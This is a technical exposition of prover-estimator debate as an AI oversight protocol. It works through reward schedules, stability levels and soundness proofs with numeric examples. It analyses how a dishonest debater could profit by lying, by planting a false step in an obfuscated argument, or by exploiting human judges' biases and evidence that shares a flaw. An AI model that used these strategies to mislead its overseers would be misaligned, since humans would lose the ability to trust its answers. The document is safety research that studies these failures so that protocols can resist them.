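Theorem 6.1 extends the result to a distribution of questions. If provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction γ of the questions, then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, the honest prover's expected reward over the random draws is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Stability has to hold at every claim the debate might reach under the prover's strategy, not only at the first split.

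### Two arguments at the same stakes

The numbers below come from applying the paper's formulas to two invented arguments. Each has two splits, and the designer sets the stakes for ρ = 4, so *r* is 1/4. The initial reward is 1/64, and the stakes in rounds 2, 1 and 0 are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If the estimator is honest, the prover ends up with 1/64, or 0.0156, for either argument.

In the first argument, every claim rests on a majority of twelve pieces of evidence, eight of which hold, so each split has a level of 4. The original claim is true, but the estimator gives it a probability of 0, so the prover gets no initial reward.

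In round 2 the estimator supports its lie by giving each of the eight good pieces a probability of 0.75, correlated so that exactly two of them always fail together. This distribution implies a probability of 0 for the original claim, so the estimator loses nothing. The prover continues with one of the eight, and the estimator gives each good piece of evidence for that claim a probability of 0.9375, again with failures in pairs. The implied probability is 0.75, as before. In this round, the random draw still gives the prover a gain of 0.0625 three times out of four and a loss of 0.1875 the fourth time, for an average of zero. In round 0 a person confirms the last claim, and the prover collects 1 − 0.9375 = 0.0625. By lying, the estimator has lost four times as much as it would have by being honest.

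The prover would not have reduced its penalty by giving up the lie earlier. If it admits the truth about the subclaims in round 2, it corrects an error of 1 at a stake of 1/16. If it does so in round 1, it corrects an error of 1/4 at a stake of 1/4. The penalty is 0.0625 for all three choices, because the stake grows each round by the same factor as the error shrinks.

The second argument is a proof with 10 lemmas of 10 steps each. All the steps are correct and necessary, so each split has a level of 10. The estimator lies by giving the same probabilities as in the prime-number example: 0 for the conclusion, 0.9 for each lemma and 0.99 for each step of the chosen lemma. As before, the prover receives only 0.01. An honest estimator would have lost 0.0156, so the estimator does better by lying.

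The table shows the prover's average reward for each way of handling the lie. The last column shows the average rewards for the same proof after the designer resets the stakes for ρ = 10.

| What the estimator does | Evidence, stakes for ρ = 4 | Proof, stakes for ρ = 4 | Proof, stakes for ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest throughout | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.001 |
| Lies, then admits the truth in round 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
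| Lies, then admits the truth in round 1 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Lies until a person judges in round 0 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the proof and stakes for ρ = 4, the estimator's error shrinks tenfold each round while the stake grows only fourfold, so the estimator does best by delaying the truth as long as possible. The new stakes of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 remove this incentive to lie, because every way of lying now gives the estimator ten times the loss that honesty does, but they also reduce the honest prover's reward from 0.0156 to 0.001.

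### Lies that begin in the middle of a debate

Against the proof with stakes for ρ = 4, an estimator can do better by answering the original question honestly and lying later. It gives the conclusion a probability of 1, and the prover receives 0.0156. In round 2 the estimator claims that exactly one of the ten lemmas is false. This lowers the implied probability of the conclusion, but the prover has said "too low", so it loses 0.0625. In round 1 the estimator claims that exactly one of the ten steps is wrong. The implied probability of the lemma falls from 0.9 to 0, and the prover loses 0.9 · 0.25 = 0.225. In round 0 the person confirms a step to which the estimator gave 0.9, so the prover recovers only 0.1. The prover's average payoff for a correct answer and a correct proof is −0.17.

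A cautious prover can avoid these losses by saying "about right", which brings no reward or penalty in that round. But if it does this in every round, it can receive only the initial reward, which an estimator can withhold without penalty by lying at the start. Against the consistent lie in the previous example, a prover with a correct answer and this proof cannot receive more than 0.01, whatever it says in each round.

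If the stakes match the argument, the estimator gains nothing from later lies. With stakes set for ρ = 10 and the same behaviour from the estimator, the prover gains 0.001 at the start, loses 0.01 and 0.09, and gains 0.1 at the end. Its total is 0.001, the same as it would be with an honest estimator.

Brown-Cohen and Irving explain completeness more informally. At some point the estimator, or finally the person, has to tell the truth, and the reward available in that round is larger than all the earlier rewards combined. This intuition is useful, but it leaves out the size of the error, which is multiplied by the stake to give the prover's reward. In the example that ended at −0.17, the prover lost even though the final stake of 1 was more than three times the sum of all the earlier stakes, because the error it could exploit at the end was only 0.1.

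Losses of this size also mean that stability can fail only rarely. If one question in twelve had only such a proof, and the estimator lied in this way about only those questions, the prover's average reward would be zero. With ρ = 4 and two splits, the paper's theorem about trained debaters guarantees that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if provability and stability each fail on at most one question in 6,400.

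### Choosing the reward ratio

A designer has to choose *r* before the debate begins, and that choice limits how unstable an honest argument may be. Brown-Cohen and Irving note that, in their version of the rules, the reward ratio implicitly forces the prover to make arguments of a certain stability. If the designer sets the stakes assuming ρ = 4, an argument with a level of 3 is safe and one with a level of 10 is not, even if both are correct and the prover can answer every subclaim.

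The next table applies this to debates with 12 subclaims per claim. Each row also covers the arguments in the rows above it.

| Stakes set for | Honest arguments that become safe | Guaranteed reward, 2 splits | Guaranteed reward, 4 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | Majorities in which all 12 pieces hold | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| ρ = 4 | Majorities in which at least 8 hold | 0.016 | 0.00098 |
| ρ = 7 | Any true majority | 0.0029 | 0.000059 |
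| ρ = 12 | Any argument, including a proof that needs all 12 steps | 0.00058 | 0.000004 |

In principle, a designer can therefore avoid any assumption about stability by setting ρ equal to the width. But this makes the reward for honest answers very small, which weakens the training signal. Each additional split divides the reward by ρ again, so the signal gets weaker with depth.

Setting ρ too high lowers the reward on every question. If the stakes assume ρ = 10 and there are two splits, a prover with unanimous evidence receives only 0.001 from an honest estimator, with no bonus if its argument is more stable than the rules require. Setting ρ too low keeps the reward for easy questions high but can leave honest provers unprotected on harder ones. Underestimating ρ is worse, because it can remove the guarantee, while overestimating only shrinks it. A designer who is unsure how stable the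 arguments will be should therefore start with a high value and lower it only with evidence about the arguments provers produce.

A level of exactly 1 needs separate treatment. If every claim has a single true alternative that settles it, the formula gives *r* = 1, so all the stakes are equal. The honest prover is then sure of a reward of 1, but the estimator loses nothing by lying, since *r*^*d* and *r*^(*d*+1) are the same. The designer can set the stakes for ρ = 2 instead, because a 1-stable argument is also 2-stable.

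The derivation also allows schedules that the paper does not use. The errors cancel as long as each stake, multiplied by the stability level of that round's split, equals the next stake. If the designer knows that the first split will always be into 10 necessary lemmas, and that each lemma will rest on evidence with a stability level of 4, stakes of 1/40, 1/4 and 1 are enough. The initial reward only has to be smaller than the first stake, so it could be a quarter of that stake, or about 0.006. That is six times the reward under a uniform schedule for ρ = 10. This variant follows from the completeness calculation alone, so a designer would have to check that soundness still holds.

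### Checking the stability level directly

The reward schedule enforces its limit on instability only indirectly. If a prover's argument is too unstable, nothing in the rules identifies the problem, and the prover simply tends to earn less. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the schedule with an explicit check. Their protocol also fixes ρ in advance, but it has a winner and a loser instead of a series of payments. It works as follows:

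1. The prover answers the question, splits the claim and commits to an answer, true or false, for every subclaim. If these answers do not imply its answer to the claim, it loses.
2. The opponent computes the stability level of the split, using the prover's answers. If the level is above ρ, the prover loses immediately.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights in the dual linear program, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
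4. After *d* splits, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover wins if the person agrees with its answer.

An honest prover that has a provable argument within the limit wins every time, because its answers are consistent, each split passes the check, and the person agrees with it at the end. The proof doesn't rely on expected rewards or cancellation. The opponent only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to compute the weights, and doesn't have to know which subclaims are true.

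Li and colleagues give an example in which a claim is true if a majority of the papers in a field support it. If the prover says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one mistaken paper among the 50 would reverse the conclusion, and the opponent would have to check them all. The level is 50, so the argument fails at once in a debate with a limit of 4. If the prover says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim, the level is about 4 and the debate continues.

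The check relies on the prover's own answers, which a dishonest prover can falsify to make an argument look stable. In this example it could claim that 66 papers support the conclusion when at most 49 do. At least 17 of those answers would then be false, so an opponent that picks one of the 66 at random would find a false one about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues prove that, with two splits at a limit of 4, a prover with a wrong answer loses at least one debate in 16. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a correct answer scores at least 0.0625 more on average than a wrong one, compared with about 0.0156 in prover-estimator debate with stakes for the same level.

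The two protocols treat an honest prover with an unstable argument differently. With the ten-lemma proof and a limit of 4, the explicit check makes the prover lose in the first round, before anyone examines a lemma. In prover-estimator debate, the same prover could still earn 0.0156 from an honest estimator but would have no protection from a dishonest one. The explicit check is easier to diagnose, because a designer can measure how often the limit excludes an argument by counting the debates that end at step 2.

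## Why false arguments fail even without stability

Stability protects an honest prover from a dishonest estimator, but an honest estimator doesn't need it for protection against a dishonest prover. For example, an obfuscated argument might have ten steps, nine true and one false, which makes its conclusion false. Both debaters know this, but they can only guess which step is false. As in the prime-number example, the estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 0.9. These estimates are consistent with each other, so the prover earns nothing until a person judges a step.

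If the prover then says that 0.9 is too low for the step it has chosen, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the step is true and loses 0.9 in the one where it is false. The average gain is 0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" reverses the signs, so the average is still zero. The prover can gain on average only if it has information about the flaw's location that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect.

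### The same estimates against an honest proof

If all ten steps are true, an estimator that gives the same probabilities is lying, but exposing the lie earns the prover only 0.1. Penalizing any estimator that rejects a conclusion while giving each of its steps 0.9 would also penalize an honest estimator facing the obfuscated argument, which has to give exactly those answers. No other rule avoids the problem, because any rule that rewards the true proof well must reward the false one almost as well. Both sides make the same statements in the two debates, and the person's judgment differs only if the prover happens to choose the false step, which has a one in ten chance. The average reward can therefore differ between the two cases by at most a tenth of the range of possible rewards, or a hundredth with two levels of ten steps.

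Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol rejects both false arguments and unstable true ones. This does not disadvantage an honest prover that can find one stable argument for its answer, since training will steer it towards the argument that is rewarded. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview, Barnes wrote that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a protocol can be sound simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The soundness theorem adds to this by showing that an estimator with limited computing power can reject false arguments under rules that still reward stable true ones.

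### What the estimator has to achieve

The theorem covers every strategy the prover might use, not only random guessing. For each strategy there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

P[the prover's answer is correct] / ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

The designer can make the margin η arbitrarily small, but a smaller margin requires more computation by the estimator. With two splits and stakes for ρ = 4, a prover that is right on 80% of questions averages at most 0.0125 + η, and one that is always wrong averages at most η. The theorem holds however unstable the prover's splits are, even if the prover cannot answer its own subclaims. It assumes that the rule gives the right answer whenever the subclaim answers are right, but a majority vote over correlated evidence can fail to do this.

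The estimator reaches this bound by giving probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, introduced the underlying idea for programs that predict events such as a patient's survival. Imagine a medical board that receives patients' files. Some list what really happened to the patient after five years, and others list an outcome drawn at random from the program's prediction. The program is outcome indistinguishable if no test available to the board accepts real outcomes noticeably more or less often than simulated ones. In symbols, every test *A* in a given set must satisfy

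|P[*A* accepts a real outcome] − P[*A* accepts a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε.

Such a program's predictions may contain very little information. If half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which, a prediction of ½ for everyone passes. Dwork and colleagues warn that a model can therefore be wrong about every individual without any efficient test detecting it. This would be a serious defect for a doctor using the model, but an estimator only has to stop the prover from gaining an advantage.

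When the board can see the prediction for each patient, the requirement is closely related to multi-calibration. About 90% of the patients to whom the program gives a 90% chance of survival must survive, and the same must hold within every subgroup that the tests can pick out. In a debate, one such subgroup is the subclaims that the prover chooses to pursue and whose estimates it calls "too low". If the estimator gives these subclaims 0.9, about 90% of them must be true.

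The size a predictor needs depends on how much access the tests have to it. If a test uses only the prediction for the current case, a predictor of size proportional to *s*/ε² is enough, where *s* is the size of the tests. If the tests can also query the predictor on other cases, the known construction grows exponentially in 1/ε², and Dwork and colleagues give evidence that a steep increase is unavoidable. Prover-estimator debate needs only the smaller predictor, because the prover receives probabilities only for the subclaims it has proposed. The soundness proof would not cover a design that let the prover try many splits on the estimator before committing to one.

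### Constructing the estimator

The proof fixes the prover's strategy first and then builds an estimator for each round against it:

1. Give each of the 2^*q* combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test whose average result on the true answers differs by at least δ from its average on answers drawn from the current probabilities. Here δ is a small tolerance.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities a little in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
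4. Repeat until no test finds a difference of δ.

The tests are short calculations that can run the prover's own strategy. For example, one test works out which step the prover would choose, what it would say about that step, and how much it would gain.

Suppose two of the ten steps cite outside results, and the false step is one of these two in 60% of arguments. If the estimator gives 0.9 to every step, a prover that notices the pattern can choose a citing step and say "too high". The step is true only 70% of the time, so the prover gains 0.2 on average. A test on citing steps detects the same difference, and the updates move the estimator towards 0.7 for citing steps and 0.95 for the others. At those values the prover has no advantage, although neither debater has found the flaw in any particular argument.

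This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a list of numbers to reduce the most recent loss. Over *T* updates, its average loss exceeds that of any fixed choice by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√*T*. The true answers are one such fixed choice and have zero loss, so the procedure's average loss is at most 3 · √(2^*q*/*T*). The procedure updates only when it finds a loss of at least δ, so it stops after at most 9 · 2^*q*/δ² updates.

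Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because step 2 compares the estimates with the true answers, which may take exponential computing power to find. The finished estimator contains only a list of the tests that led to updates and the direction of each update, so it doesn't need the true answers. To estimate the probabilities for a new set of subclaims, it starts from equal probabilities and repeats the updates in order, running the prover whenever a test requires it.

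### Why the proof does not need stability

The reward in round *k* is *r*^*k* · *a*_*k* · (*m*_*k* − *p*_*k*), where *m*_*k* comes from a draw on the estimator's distribution. Calculating this reward is one of the tests, so replacing the draw with the true answers to the subclaims changes the average reward by less than δ.

With the true answers, the rule returns the true value of the current claim, and the average of *r*^*k* · *a*_*k* · (truth − *p*_*k*) is what remains. The probability *p*_*k* is the estimator's marginal probability from the previous round. The prover's choice of that subclaim, and the direction in which it says the estimator is wrong, form another test on the previous round's distribution. This average is therefore also below δ, and the prover gains less than 2δ in the round. (For the original question, the same argument applies to the estimator's first probability.)

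Round 0 works the same way, except that the person's judgment replaces the draw. Here the proof relies on the rule that the prover supplies its piece without seeing the rest of the debate. Otherwise the prover could say "too high" and then supply a deliberately bad piece.

The initial reward is also a test, and it averages at most δ more than *r*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The other rewards add roughly 2*d*δ in total, so setting δ to about η/(2*d*) gives the theorem.

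None of these steps depends on how far a small error in the subclaims can spread. In the completeness proof, the honest prover knows only that the marginal probabilities are nearly right, so it needs stability to draw a conclusion about the claim above them. The soundness proof uses the rule itself to test the joint distribution. For a ten-step proof, the estimator's draws must be "all ten true" about as often as the ten steps really are all true, as far as the prover's tests can detect. The argument therefore works for a very sensitive rule as well as for a stable one, provided the rule is quick to compute.

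### What the estimator costs

The resulting estimator is a circuit, which is a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate may also run the prover once. The circuit has size O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²), where *n* is the length of the question.

The factor 2^(3*q*) comes from writing out the joint distribution. There are 2^*q* combinations of answers, the number of updates grows with 2^*q*, and each update changes up to 2^*q* probabilities. This gives 2^(2*q*), and outputting the whole distribution adds another factor of 2^*q* in the proof. For *q* = 10 the factor is 2^30, about 1.07 billion, and for *q* = 12 it is about 69 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a constant that does not grow with the question, so the formula still counts as a moderate overhead in complexity theory. They also mention another algorithm whose computation grows only linearly with the number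 of combinations, but it adds a factor that can be as large as the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks.

The margin η is a second drawback. With two splits and stakes for ρ = 4, an honest prover facing an honest estimator earns 0.0156. If η were 0.02, the bound would allow a prover that is always wrong to earn more than that. The bound is therefore useful only if η is much smaller than 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Theorem 6.2, which describes fully trained debaters, sets η to ε/ρ^(*d*+1) and guarantees correct answers on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions. The 5ε consists of 2ε for questions where stability or provability fails, ε for the margin η, and 2ε for imperfect training.

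Circuit size grows with 1/η², and therefore with ρ^(2(*d*+1)). The table gives the factor 1/η² for ε = 0.01:

| Stakes set for | 1/η², 2 splits | 1/η², 4 splits |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | 640,000 | 10 million |
| ρ = 4 | 41 million | 10 billion |
| ρ = 7 | 1.2 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| ρ = 12 | 30 billion | 620 trillion |

The relevant ρ is the one the designer chose when setting the stakes, so a dishonest prover cannot increase the accuracy required of the estimator by making a false argument less stable. Instability never rules out safety, but a designer who wants to admit less stable honest arguments needs a more accurate estimator, because the reward for honesty that it has to protect is smaller.

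Narrow splits require much smaller circuits. A proof of 1,000 necessary steps needs three successive ten-way splits, with ρ = 10, while one of 1,024 steps needs ten successive two-way splits, with ρ = 2. For the same ε, the formula gives a circuit nearly 200 million times smaller for the two-way splits, and the honest prover's reward is about five times larger. The two versions amplify errors almost equally, so a designer who considered only stability would miss this difference.

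These figures are upper bounds from one proof, with unknown constants. A neural network that has learned where mistakes tend to occur does not have to list a billion numbers. But the figures show how loose the phrase "comparable computing power" is in the theorem.

### Finding the estimator by training

The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it does not show that training will find it. In the discussion of the 2025 overview, Jacob Pfau asked whether Barnes thought the mere existence of small estimator circuits was too weak to matter in practice. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make a similar criticism of debate theory in general. They study debaters that do not know how the judge decides and receive only one verdict per question. In some of their examples, opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating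 debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Their judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on whole debates, so the result does not transfer directly to a protocol that rewards probability estimates.

The order in which the two strategies are chosen adds another difficulty. The proof builds an estimator for a prover whose strategy is already fixed, and a different prover may need a different estimator. This corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against a nearly optimal response. Li and colleagues call this kind of guarantee "technically much weaker" than one in which each side has a single strategy that works against any strategy the other side uses. Their own protocol gives the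 opponent such a strategy.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that designers can check whether training has succeeded by looking at the prover's average payoff. This works only if the estimator is good, because a prover can also get a high payoff by exploiting a poorly trained estimator. Designers would therefore need separate evidence that training the estimator further does not reduce the prover's payoff.

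### Safety on average

In the ten-step example, the flaw in any one argument has a fixed position. If a prover chooses step 3 and the flaw is in step 7, the prover gains 0.1 every time the debaters run that debate. It loses on other questions, where the step it chooses is the false one. With one split and stakes for ρ = 10, an honest prover gains 0.01 from an honest estimator. A false answer therefore earns the prover ten times as much as a true one in nine debates out of ten, and true answers have the higher average reward only because of the large loss in the tenth.

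The average also hides rare mistakes, because a prover that is wrong on one question in a thousand loses only a thousandth of its reward. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a few mistakes could cause. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot cause egregious harm, from high-stakes settings, where they can, and uses debate mainly for the first kind. A guarantee about averages is well suited to routine, reversible code changes, but much less so to a single decision about whether to release a dangerous system.

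For stable arguments, the later protocol of Li and colleagues suggests that a guarantee of this average kind is unnecessary, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed it was needed. The protocol's minimum loss rate for wrong answers holds on every individual question. With two splits and a limit of 4, that rate is one debate in 16, so 72 repetitions catch a wrong answer with a probability of at least 99%.

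### When the prover knows more than the estimator

A prover that has planted a false step knows where it is. If the estimator gives every step 0.9, the prover can choose that step, say "too high" and gain 0.9. Gurkenglas asked about this case in a comment on the 2025 overview. Irving answered that similar models are not enough by themselves, that the estimator should also be able to read the prover's thoughts or context, and that some condition of the form "B knows what A knows" is indispensable.

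The theorem satisfies this condition by letting the estimator run the prover. An estimator that assigns every step a probability of 0.9 and then runs the prover would see it choose step 7 and say "too high". The estimator could then lower its probability for step 7 before the real debate. In practice, this requires a copy of the prover with the same private information. If the prover wrote the code in an earlier session that only it remembers, a fresh copy of the same model may not be enough.

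Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that designers can count on having two equally capable AI systems, or on one of them being truthful. They instead propose single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays correct when a small fraction of answers are wrong, or whose source of answers has a special algebraic structure. The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate replaces the assumption of a truthful debater with one about incentives, since the estimator gets a higher reward for giving good probabilities. It still assumes equal abilities.

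### Errors in human judgment

The theorem treats the person's judgments as correct by definition. In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people are systematically biased, for instance by always judging positively worded claims probable and negatively worded ones improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it can exploit the bias. The estimator could try to predict the person's judgments instead of the truth, but those judgments may not be consistent with each other. Steiner expected the prover to catch the estimator either disagreeing with the person or contradicting itself.

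Suppose a false conclusion rests on ten steps, and the prover words them so that the person accepts all of them, including the false one. The debate has one split, with stakes set for ρ = 10. An estimator that rejects the conclusion and gives each step a probability of 0.9 loses 0.1 when the person accepts the chosen step. An estimator that accepts the false conclusion and all its steps loses only the initial reward of 0.01, so the rewards favour agreeing with the false answer.

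Irving replied that debate is a quick way to evaluate a large computation that people could in principle carry out in full by judging every branch. Safety then depends on whether the full computation would be safe even with small changes, and whether debate training produces a result close to it. Systematic bias can break the first condition before the protocol has any effect. He was particularly worried about plans to use such methods for automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

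An earlier post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), proposed a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debater who opposes the claim may replace the person's answers with its own on any set of questions no larger than that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors. Irving was unsure how much of this result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

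The remedy depends on which questions one uses to measure the fraction. People might be wrong on only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer most debates towards those questions. Designers can observe which questions their trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that people are reliable on them. The opponent must also be consistent about which answers it rejects. Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent at the start and asking that copy whether to reject each answer, with random checks that it does not reject too many. The copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

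A low error rate in the judge may not be enough for training either. Lechner and colleagues construct learning problems in which the best learner makes at most *D* mistakes if the judge is perfect, but any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *D* · *k* if the judge errs in *k* debates. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each attempt, *k* wrong labels add only slightly more than *k* mistakes in the long run.

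Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the relevant questions have no known answers to check people against. He also suggested that an opponent allowed to change even a tiny fraction of all answers could change every answer relevant to the question under debate. Irving proposed two ways to set ε. Larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes produce better answers, and comparing people's answers with these gives a rough estimate of their error rate, provided that the designer knows which distribution of questions to sample from. Otherwise, designers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second method chooses ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.

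## Building stable arguments from independent evidence

One general method for making honest arguments stable appeared in the 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper. It replaces each human judgment with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, and repeats the voting at every level of the argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving credit the idea to John von Neumann, who described in 1956 how to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

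In this method, a circuit designer makes several copies of each part and passes on the majority output. If three copies fail independently, each 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The designer repeats the vote after every layer so that errors cannot build up through the circuit.

### The 2025 theorem

The recipe works only if there is enough evidence. Definition 8.1 in the 2025 version calls a problem *s*-supported if *s* independent pieces of evidence support each human judgment in its proof. The proof needs a strong form of independence, in which each vote has a probability below ε/(4*n*) of being wrong, whatever the other votes are. Here *n* is the length of the question and ε is the error allowed in the estimator's probabilities.

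Theorem 8.3 then guarantees that there is a new version of the problem that uses votes in place of the original judgments. This new version has a decomposition that satisfies the 2025 stability condition with ρ = ½, and its answer differs from the original answer with probability at most ε/(4*n*).

In the proof, each claim is an AND or an OR of *w* inputs, and each input becomes a majority of κ votes. The estimator's error and the flaws in the evidence together make each vote wrong with probability at most 3ε/2, again whatever the other votes are. With enough votes, each majority is wrong with probability at most ε/(2*w*). There are *w* majorities, so the claim is wrong with probability at most ε/2, which is half the error allowed in each vote. The number of votes is

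κ = 3 · ln(2*w*/ε) / *D*, with *D* = ½ · ln(1/(4*p*(1 − *p*))) and *p* = 3ε/2.

*D* measures how quickly extra votes make the majority reliable, since the majority fails with probability at most e^(−κ*D*). For two inputs and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 13 votes after rounding up to an odd number. (The paper also writes the formula in a second form that leaves out the ½ and gives 7 votes. Both are enough, because the factor of 3 is larger than this step requires.)

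The amount of evidence needed grows exponentially with depth. The κ votes on a claim are independent only if each has its own evidence at every level below it, so each level of voting multiplies the evidence needed by κ. After *d* levels, each original judgment needs κ^*d* separate pieces of evidence. With 7 votes, that is 49 pieces for two levels, 2,401 for four and 282 million for ten. A person still judges only one piece per debate, but all the others have to exist.

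Wider splits reduce the number of levels, and the proof uses very wide ones. If checking the whole argument takes *n*^*c* steps, the number of inputs per claim, *w*, grows in proportion to (8/ε)^*c*. For ε = 0.01 and *c* = 1, *w* is on the order of 800, and each input has its own κ votes.

The honest prover must also be able to assess the evidence. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview, Irving pointed out that without this requirement, one could always create plenty of independent evidence by rewriting the problem as a polynomial over a finite number system. The polynomial's values at other points would be evidence about the value in question, but the prover may have no way to compute them. Whether real questions have enough usable evidence is an empirical question. In the same discussion, Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments with people might have built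 more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

### What voting achieves under the corrected definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved Theorem 8.3 for the old definition of stability, and the July 2026 version of their paper omits the theorem. One step of the proof treats independent errors as the worst case for a majority vote. That is no longer true when the definition limits only the marginal probabilities. The consequences below come from applying the 2026 definition to the 2025 construction.

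Suppose a proof has ten necessary steps, each decided by a majority of votes, and that all the steps and votes are true. The estimator's marginal error on each vote is at most 1%. The table shows how likely the conclusion is to be wrongly judged false.

| Votes per step | Independent errors | Worst correlation | Stability level ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 10% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 15% | 15 |
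| 5 | 0.01% | 16.7% | 16.7 |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 17.5% | 17.5 |

A few votes nearly eliminate the risk when errors are independent, but increase it when errors are correlated. As in the earlier example with three subclaims, an estimator can overturn a step with three votes 1.5 times as often as any single vote fails. This factor approaches 2 as the number of votes grows, so voting on every step almost doubles the level of the proof. If voting is used at every level of the argument, the doubling repeats at each one, and ten levels multiply the growth of errors by nearly 1,000.

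A larger margin lowers the level of a majority, but with many votes the level stays at about 2 or higher. As before, it is 4 when two-thirds of the evidence holds and about 2 when all of it does.

Moving the threshold makes one answer more stable and the other less stable, so it doesn't avoid this limit. Suppose a claim needs only 4 of 12 pieces of evidence instead of 7. If all 12 hold, the estimator must get 9 wrong to deny the claim, so the level falls from 2 to 1.33. But if none holds, 4 errors are enough to make the false claim look true, so the level for that case rises from 1.7 to 3.

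Majority voting is still useful when some evidence may be bad. A ten-step proof that needs three successful tests for every step has a level of 30 and fails if a single test is flawed. If two successful tests out of three are enough, the level is at most 20, even when one test has failed at every step. More evidence also makes a good margin more likely. If each piece independently holds with probability 0.9, at least 8 of 12 hold in 99.6% of cases, which keeps the level at 4 or below. With 25 pieces, at least 16 must hold to stay within the same limit, which happens in 99.99% of cases.

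These benefits do not require a vote at every level. Any part of von Neumann's circuits could fail, but in a debate a program combines the subclaims without error, so the uncertain judgments are all at the bottom. Suppose an argument rests on 1,000 of these judgments, each decided by a majority of seven independent votes, and each vote is wrong 1% of the time. The chance that any of the 1,000 majorities is wrong is about 0.03%. Voting only at the bottom requires 7 pieces of evidence per judgment instead of 7^*d*, and it incurs the factor of 2 only once.

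The prover should also split a claim into steps and votes in separate rounds. Suppose a claim has two necessary steps and seven votes on each. If the prover first splits the claim into two steps and then splits the chosen step into seven votes, the widest split has seven subclaims, compared with 14 if the prover does both at once. The estimator in the soundness proof lists every combination of the subclaims' answers, and its size grows with 2^(3*q) for a split into q subclaims. Compared with two subclaims, this factor is about 33,000 times larger for seven and 69 billion times larger for 14. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is also larger with separate rounds, at 0.125 with stakes for ρ = 2, compared with 0.08 for a single split with stakes for ρ = 3.5.

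### When all the evidence has the same flaw

Soundness doesn't depend on stability, but voting weakens the protection soundness gives. With voting, the debate determines whether most of the evidence supports the claim, and that answer is reliable only if the pieces of evidence rarely fail together.

Suppose a prover claims that a payroll program calculates overtime correctly and supports the claim with seven tests. Each test compares the program's output with an expected value, and each gives the wrong verdict for 1% of programs. If their errors are independent, a majority of the tests are wrong for about one program in three million. But suppose the prover took all seven expected values from the same table, and for 1% of programs the table contains the same mistake as the program. Each test still has an error rate of 1%, but the tests are all wrong together, so the majority is also wrong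 for 1% of programs, and adding hundreds more tests based on the same table would not reduce that rate.

If the program and the table share a mistake, every test passes. The person judging the debate correctly confirms this and cannot see the mistake in any single test. With one split and stakes for ρ = 2, an estimator that accepts the false claim loses the initial reward of 0.25. An estimator that suspects the table and gives the claim a probability of 0 must say that four of the seven tests fail. It can spread this doubt evenly by giving each test a 3/7 probability of passing. When the person confirms that the chosen test passes, the estimator loses 4/7, or about 0.57. The rewards therefore favour the wrong answer, even though the soundness theorem still holds for the question of whether most tests pass.

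Even a small shared flaw limits how reliable a majority vote can be. If the common table accounts for only a tenth of each test's errors, the majority still fails for at least 0.1% of programs, however many tests the prover adds. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* adds that if one prover, or one family of similar models, generates all the evidence, the same blind spot is likely to affect it at several points in the argument. A single flaw can then overturn the votes on several claims.

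The 2025 version of the paper acknowledges that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", which supply the human judgments. A judgment about one piece of evidence shows whether that piece is right in this case, but independence depends on how often the pieces would be wrong together across many cases. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately say whether the pieces are independent. The prover also chooses the evidence, so a dishonest prover can look for pieces that share a flaw.

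### Counting effective votes

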